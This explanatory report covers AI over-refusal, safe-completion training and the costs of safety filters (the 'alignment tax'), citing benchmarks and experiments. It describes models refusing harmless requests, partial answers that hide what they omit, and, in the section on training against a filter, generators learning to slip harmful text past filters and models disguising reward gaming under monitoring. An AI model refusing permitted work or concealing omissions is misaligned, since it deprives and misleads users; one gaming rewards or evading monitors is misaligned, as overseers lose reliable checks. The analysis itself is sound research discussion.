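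The participants were playing a role, and each exchange was a single question and answer. The questions were also ordinary, such as what the benefits of a balanced diet are, so a refusal may have seemed absurd. Refusing to answer a question about virology might reduce satisfaction less, because the user can see a reason for the refusal, or more, because the user needs the answer.

One experiment suggests that explanations for refusals lose their value when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate 18 answers each, of which none, two or four were refusals. The system refused for lack of reliable information, not for safety, so this was not a replication of the earlier experiment. With two refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only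 from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated them as less accurate than true ones. A developer who judged a system by satisfaction alone would therefore encourage it to guess. Average satisfaction over a whole session is also a poor measure of how much users dislike individual refusals. Participants strongly disliked the refusals themselves, but those who saw two explained refusals among the 18 answers had an average satisfaction of 3.21, compared with 3.38 for those who saw none.

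### What over-refusal benchmarks count

An over-refusal benchmark is a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, usually scored by the share that a model refuses. XSTest, an early example, includes questions in which an alarming word has an innocent meaning, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program). It also includes similar but unsafe questions, so that a model can't score well by answering everything. OR-Bench uses a language model to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones, which produces many more prompts than people could write. CASE-Bench (2025) supplies a context that makes a suspicious request acceptable. Zheng and colleagues used 440 of its requests to see how models' responses change with the context.

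Reported refusal rates vary widely. Nahar and colleagues cite a rate of 23.4% for Qwen2-VL, a model that handles text and images, on the harmless prompts in a benchmark called XSB. Anthropic reported rates between 0.01% and 0.49% for Fable 5 on the company's own prompts. The prompts differ too much for these figures to show which model is more cautious in everyday use.

Small changes to a prompt can affect whether a model refuses. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which studies how models choose between a gamble and a certain outcome, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused one task on 89% of calls when the gamble came first and on 1% when the certain outcome did. Two slightly older models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, never refused. The researchers couldn't find the cause because the safety filter returned no reason for its refusals.

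A count of wrong refusals doesn't measure lost quality, partly because the benchmark uses prompts chosen for being likely to cause refusals. A model that wrongly refuses 10% of these prompts might wrongly refuse one in 10,000 ordinary requests, or most of a specialist's requests. The count also gives every refusal the same weight, whether the user can rephrase the question in ten seconds or has to abandon a project.

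Partial answers are a further problem because they don't count as refusals. Suppose one model refuses 10% of harmless requests without explanation and answers the rest fully, while another refuses none but answers 40% only partially. Using the satisfaction scores from the experiment above, the first model would average 5.3 and the second 5.1. The benchmark would still rank the second model higher, because its refusal rate is 0%. A developer who tries to lower the refusal count may therefore end up with a less useful model.

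### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's *safe-completion training* rewards a model for giving as much help as it safely can. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal training depends too much on how a request sounds. They worded a request for the same calculations about igniting a fireworks material in two ways. OpenAI's model o3 answered the neutral version in detail and refused the blunter one.

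With safe-completion training, the model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without practical details, and a refusal with alternatives. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it writes many answers and learns to prefer those with a high reward. The reward for an answer is

r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving clear reasons and useful alternatives. Suppose a detailed answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 but a safety score of only 0.1, while a bare refusal has a helpfulness of 0.1 and a safety score of 1. Their rewards are 0.09 and 0.10. A safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.6 gets 0.60, so the model learns to write overviews. With a threshold, by contrast, two answers just below the cut-off are equally acceptable however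 much they differ in usefulness.

To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, with otherwise identical training. Each version wrote four answers to each of about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects. A model judge rated the safe-completion version safer on *dual-use* prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the rest. Among safe answers, its helpfulness score was slightly higher for harmless and dual-use prompts and more than a point higher for malicious ones, on a scale from 1 to 4.

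OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5, which it had trained with the new method. The share of safe answers to dual-use prompts was 9 percentage points higher for GPT-5. But the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI had relaxed some of its rules, for example by allowing a broad overview of common car-theft methods.

On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two experimental versions were equally safe, but the one with safe completions was about half a point more helpful. Unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On this subject, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

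Human reviewers came to similar conclusions. On prompts about illicit behaviour, they found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. Counting each tie as half a win, the safe-completion version had a win rate of 61.5%. The reviewers also rated its answers safe 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version.

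The gain in helpfulness depends partly on the scale the model judge used. A bare refusal gets 1 and safety advice gets 2, even if the user wanted neither, so a model can gain a point on malicious prompts just by refusing more constructively. The judge also scored helpfulness only for safe answers, so a detailed but unsafe answer to a dual-use question didn't raise the refusal-trained version's average. The improvement was small on harmless prompts, where the result is most relevant to false rejections.

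### Partial answers that hide what is missing

A user who gets a partial answer may take it for a complete one. Someone who asks how to store household chemicals safely might follow general advice without knowing that the model has left out a dangerous combination. After a refusal, they would at least have known to look elsewhere. The partial answers in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues carry this risk because they were designed to appear cooperative and not mention any omission. Their effect on users resembles that of the hidden filter Anthropic withdrew from Fable 5.

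Participants noticed some of the difference, rating partial answers 1.3 points lower than full ones for how far the chatbot had complied. But they rated partial answers about as transparent as explained refusals (4.4 and 4.3 out of 7), although the chatbot said it was withholding something only in the refusals. The experiment probably understates the harm of partial answers, because satisfaction scores can't include harm from an omission that the user hasn't discovered.

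A partial answer can meet this objection by saying what it leaves out. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the fireworks question, it first declined to provide specific currents and resistances, then pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. The reward encourages this openness by counting clear reasons as help, but doesn't require it in every general answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes another approach, which keeps the refusal but steers the model towards adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

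Users may be less satisfied when a model is open about withholding help. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, redirections, which were open about declining, scored 2.7 when the motive was harmless, compared with 4.1 for partial answers. Redirections may also have contained less of what people wanted, so openness may not explain the whole difference. The Arena votes are more encouraging about openness. Ethical disclaimers, which state a concern but still attempt the task, won outright against 27% of ordinary answers, while ethical refusals won against 4%. A fairer test would show people the same partial answer with and without a sentence about what is missing, then ask what they believe they still need to find out.

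### Why redrawn text does better

In about 47.7% of comparisons in the story experiment, raters preferred accepted text to text that the filter would have rejected. The nearest figure for refusals is the Arena win rate of 28.5%, which would be lower if it included only votes against ordinary answers. If a system refused the 26% of completions that the final story filter rejected, and each refusal won at the Arena rate, the overall win rate would be 0.74 × 50% + 0.26 × 28.5%, or about 44.4%, instead of the measured 49.4%. With the same false positives, the shortfall from 50% would be about nine times as large.

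Much of this difference arises because readers of redrawn text never see a refusal, whereas Chatbot Arena users often see one next to an answer that does what they asked. A partial answer falls in between, since it stays on the subject but may omit the detail the user most wanted.

The people judging also wanted different things. Arena users voted on answers to their own questions, while the story raters only chose the better sentence and had no stake in how the scene continued. If a toxicologist asks for a particular dose, a fluent replacement that omits it would be of little use to them, but a rater who doesn't need the dose might not notice the omission. Neither study compared refusing and redrawing on the same requests, so the ninefold difference can't be attributed to redrawing alone.

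## What the results imply for the alignment tax

The alignment tax of a strict filter can include worse text, more computation, slower answers, and acceptable requests being refused or sent to a weaker model. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single figure for the tax is easy to misread.

### How the term developed

In a 2020 talk, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped start the story project, described two ways of dealing with the tax. The reference entry *alignment tax* summarises them as finding ways to pay it, for example by persuading developers or helping them coordinate, and reducing it by making AI methods easier to align.

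Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested whether a simple form of alignment made models weaker. Before each task, they showed the model 14 fictional conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, totaling about 4,600 words. With this prompt, small models wrote worse Python code, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters wrote better code, so their alignment tax was negative. On the Lambada language test, the prompt caused a small loss at every size, although changes in the test's formatting affected scores much more. The researchers cautioned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more.

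*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human feedback to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. The new model lost points on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, and the researchers called this loss an alignment tax. They recovered most of it by mixing in further training on ordinary text. People still preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so the tax was negative when quality was measured by human preference.

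*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates such performance losses from the cost of development and the delay before release. InstructGPT's main training run used less than 2% of the computation that went into GPT-3, but Leike guessed that the whole project cost 5–20% as much as GPT-3's development. The work took about nine months the first time, and repeating it later would have taken three. Filters also have one-off development costs, such as paying people to label more than 166,000 story snippets.

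### The running costs of a filter

Once a filter is in use, its tax has five parts.

| Part of the tax | Formula | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of delivered text | (1 − A)(1/2 − w) | Raters compare filtered with unfiltered text |
| Extra computation | (1 + c)/A − 1 | Developers log the number of draws and the cost of each |
| Delay | (g + k)/A − g | Developers time the system with and without the filter |
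| Requests lost to refusal | (1 − b)f | Experts label a random sample of traffic |
| Capability lost to fallback | h × d | Developers run benchmarks on the same generator with filters on and off |

As before, A is the acceptance rate, w is how often raters prefer accepted to rejected text, b is the base rate and f is the false positive rate. The resources needed for one check, relative to writing one completion, are c. Writing a completion takes g seconds and checking it takes k seconds. For fallbacks, h is the share of acceptable tasks that the system diverts, and d is the stronger model's average lead on those tasks.

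The first three formulas describe a system that redraws without limit. Each applies to a single prompt, so a developer has to average the results over all prompts. If the system refuses instead of redrawing, the extra computation is c.

Delay matters more for long answers. If half of drafts pass and each check takes a tenth of a second, checking and redrawing add an average of 1.2 seconds to a sentence that takes one second to write, and about 30 seconds to an answer that takes 30. A system can save time by writing several drafts at once. With four drafts, at least one passes 94% of the time, but the developer pays for all four.

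The fallback formula requires the lead on the diverted tasks, which can differ from the average lead. In the command-line test of Claude Fable 5, the drop in the score implies a lead of about 18 points on the diverted attempts. This is more than three times the overall lead, though chance may explain part of the difference.

Leike suggests expressing lost performance as computation, by asking how much more of it the safer model needs to match the unprotected one. If it always needs the better of two answers, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, but each of those tasks would have needed one answer anyway.)

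This conversion doesn't work for refusals, because extra computation can't get a blocked prompt past the filter. A developer therefore has to report refusals separately, with an estimate of how much each one matters to the user.

### Redwood's argument for a tax near zero

In the story experiment, the largest measured overhead came from redrawing rejected sentences. Ziegler and colleagues' system needed 2 to 2.5 draws for each sentence it delivered, which is an alignment tax of 100–150% by Leike's measure. Running the filter added a little more, since it had about 11% as many parameters as the generator.

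The plan in *Redwood Research’s current project* was to avoid this cost with a generator that needed no filter. In 2022, Redwood argued that this was unnecessary. A generator without a filter has to be extremely reliable, and the team thought that it would have to invent new training methods to achieve this. If the filter stays in place, training only has to make rejections rare. The proposal had two steps:

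1. Train the generator with ordinary reinforcement learning until 99.9% of its completions pass. The average number of draws is then 1/0.999, or about 1.001.
2. Attach the filter to the generator as an extra output of the same network. The network then produces the harm score along with the text, and checking costs almost nothing.

Filtering would add about 0.1% to the computation, compared with 100–150% for redrawing in the experiment.

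Redwood never built this system. It later added a note that this and several related questions were subtler than it had thought, and that it no longer completely stood by its claims. It had acknowledged from the start that combining the two models might reduce performance, though it hoped only slightly.

Later work supports the second step. Anthropic's linear probes add very little computation because they reuse the generator's own activations. They also leave the generator unchanged, so they avoid the loss that Redwood expected from merging the models.

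The first step is more doubtful, because an average acceptance rate of 99.9% limits the extra draws to 0.1% only if the rejections are spread evenly across prompts. Suppose the filter accepts every output for 999 prompts and none for the remaining one. The average is still 99.9%, but with a limit of 100 draws per prompt, the generator makes all 100 for that one prompt, which raises the total number of draws by about 10%.

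Training against a filter can also make the filter less reliable. The generator earns the same reward for a harmless sentence as for a harmful one that the filter misses. Suppose that 2 in 100,000 completions are harmful but pass because the filter misclassifies an unusual phrase. Training might make that phrase a hundred times as common, and the acceptance rate would not reveal the increase. Rejection sampling can't do this, because it makes a completion at most 1/A times as likely as before, where A is the acceptance rate. Training with a reward for passing has no such limit unless it also keeps the generator close to the filtered distribution, as the method of Kim and colleagues does.

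There is some recent evidence for this concern. Baker and colleagues (2025), whose work Ball and Haupt discuss, showed that one model can read another's chain of reasoning and detect when it is gaming its reward. They also warned that too much training pressure can lead a model to disguise what it is doing. Their experiment monitored reasoning rather than finished text, so it supports the concern only by analogy.

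Ball and Haupt concede that even their method, which rewards distance from the threshold, could produce more of the harmful outputs that the filter confidently rates as safe. They also leave open what happens if a developer trains the generator with one filter and deploys it with another.

A developer could reduce the risk by training the generator less. An acceptance rate of 90% on every prompt lowers the extra computation to 11%, and 99% lowers it to 1%, so raising the rate from 99% to 99.9% reduces it very little further. People would also have to label fresh samples of accepted text, since a higher acceptance rate could mean either that the generator is safer or that it has become better at getting past the filter.

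### What safety training costs

Training a generator to avoid harm can also weaken unrelated abilities. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They trained a publicly available model, s1.1-32B, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. One version of the data, DirectRefusal, gave a short, fixed thought before each refusal, while the other, SafeChain, contained longer reasoning.

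| Stage of training | Average accuracy on maths and science | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and only halved the harmful answers. On another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain reduced accuracy on graduate-level science questions by 8 points without making the model safer.

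A third model, DeepSeek32B, lost only 1 point on the same science test with SafeChain, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training does less damage when the examples resemble the model's own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this explanation. Its method rewrites safety examples to match the model being trained. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher with DirectRefusal and 21.2% higher with another dataset than after training on the original examples. Accuracy also tended to fall more when the examples differed more from the model's own writing.

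Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model, so a method that causes no drop has no tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training inevitably causes, and reports that a slight loss remained even with earlier remedies. The figures from Huang and colleagues are probably not typical of commercial models, because the last stage of their simplified procedure used only safety examples. Ouyang and colleagues had already shown that mixing in ordinary text prevents much of the damage.

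A filter leaves the generator unchanged, so it mostly affects people whose requests or answers look harmful, whereas safety training can make a model worse at algebra homework. Redwood's proposal would give up part of this advantage because it reduces redrawing by changing the generator.

### When the tax is low and when it is high

A filter costs users little if the generator has many acceptable ways to do the task and harm is incidental to it. For a given prompt, let u be the share of the generator's completions that are useful, and s the share of those useful completions that the filter passes. If the system redraws, the share of delivered completions that are useful is

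u × s/A.

If s equals A, the filter is no more likely to reject a useful completion than any other, so filtering does not change usefulness.

Suppose a parent asks for the next scene of a pirate story. Of 100 drafts, 80 are good. The filter blocks 30 drafts, including 24 good ones, so 56 of the remaining 70 are good, which is still 80%. The system has to generate 1.43 drafts on average to get one that passes, and the parent gets a storm or a treasure map instead of a sword fight.

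Suppose an engineer at a hospital asks where a login program is vulnerable and how to confirm the flaw. Of 100 drafts, 40 identify the flaw and explain how to test for it, while 60 give general advice about passwords and updates. The filter passes 2 of the 40 and 58 of the 60. Only 2 of the 60 drafts that pass, about 3%, help the engineer, compared with 40% before filtering.

Standard measurements could miss this loss. The system needs only 1.67 draws per answer and never refuses, and a rater who hasn't studied the program may find the general advice good. To detect the problem, a developer could ask security engineers to collect answers they would find useful, then estimate s directly by running the filter on those answers.

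A virologist who asks which mutations help a virus evade a vaccine faces the same difficulty, because a useful answer has to name them. A more accurate filter can reduce the tax if harmful answers differ from useful ones, for example if the harmful answers include a working attack and the engineer needs only a test. If the same text would help both the virologist and an attacker, the remaining remedy is trusted access.

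### The effect of competition

Competition can push developers to loosen filters that reduce output quality. Leike argues that customers who care about a capability will move to a less aligned rival that performs better, and that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where switching is easy. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose conservative safeguards hindered some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and became more widely used, though Leike notes that they differed in other ways. Ouyang and colleagues similarly warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax.

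Strict filters can also let a developer release a model that it would otherwise hold back. Anthropic estimates that releasing Fable 5 with broad filters saved weeks or months of waiting. If Anthropic would never have offered the unfiltered model to everyone, the public's alternative was Opus 4.8. The filtered model scored 1.6 points higher than Opus 4.8 in the command-line test, so by that comparison the broad filters came with a gain.

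Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the possible harm the developer would bear. Suppose a model is worth 100 to its developer without a filter and 80 with one, and the expected harm to everyone is 300 without the filter and 5 with it. The developer bears a share e of that harm, through lawsuits, regulation, lost reputation or its own concern for the victims.

- If e is below about 7%, releasing the model without the filter pays best, because the filter costs 20 and saves the developer less than that (295 × 0.07 is about 20).
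- If e is between 7% and 33%, the developer would release the model either way but prefers to keep the filter.
- If e is above 33%, releasing the unfiltered model would cost the developer more than it earns, so the filter makes the release possible.

Competition changes these limits. If customers leave for less restricted rivals, raising the filter's cost to the developer from 20 to 60, the developer will keep the filter only if e is above about 20%. Enforceable standards have the opposite effect, by increasing the developer's share of the harm or stopping rivals from offering unfiltered models. They are one way of getting developers to pay the tax, which is the first of Christiano's two approaches.

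Fable 5 fits both views, since Anthropic later loosened some of the filters from the early release. Competition may have played a part, but the company also had more accurate filters by then. Neither this case nor DALL·E 2 isolates the effect of competition.

The alignment tax matters less for work that does not have to compete in a market. Leike expects AI systems to do alignment research, and thinks a tax of 10 or even 100 times the original computation might be acceptable there. If the research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to only 11%. Delay would still be a serious problem, because if alignment research fell behind, developers would have to coordinate to slow or pause AI progress, which Leike considers very difficult.
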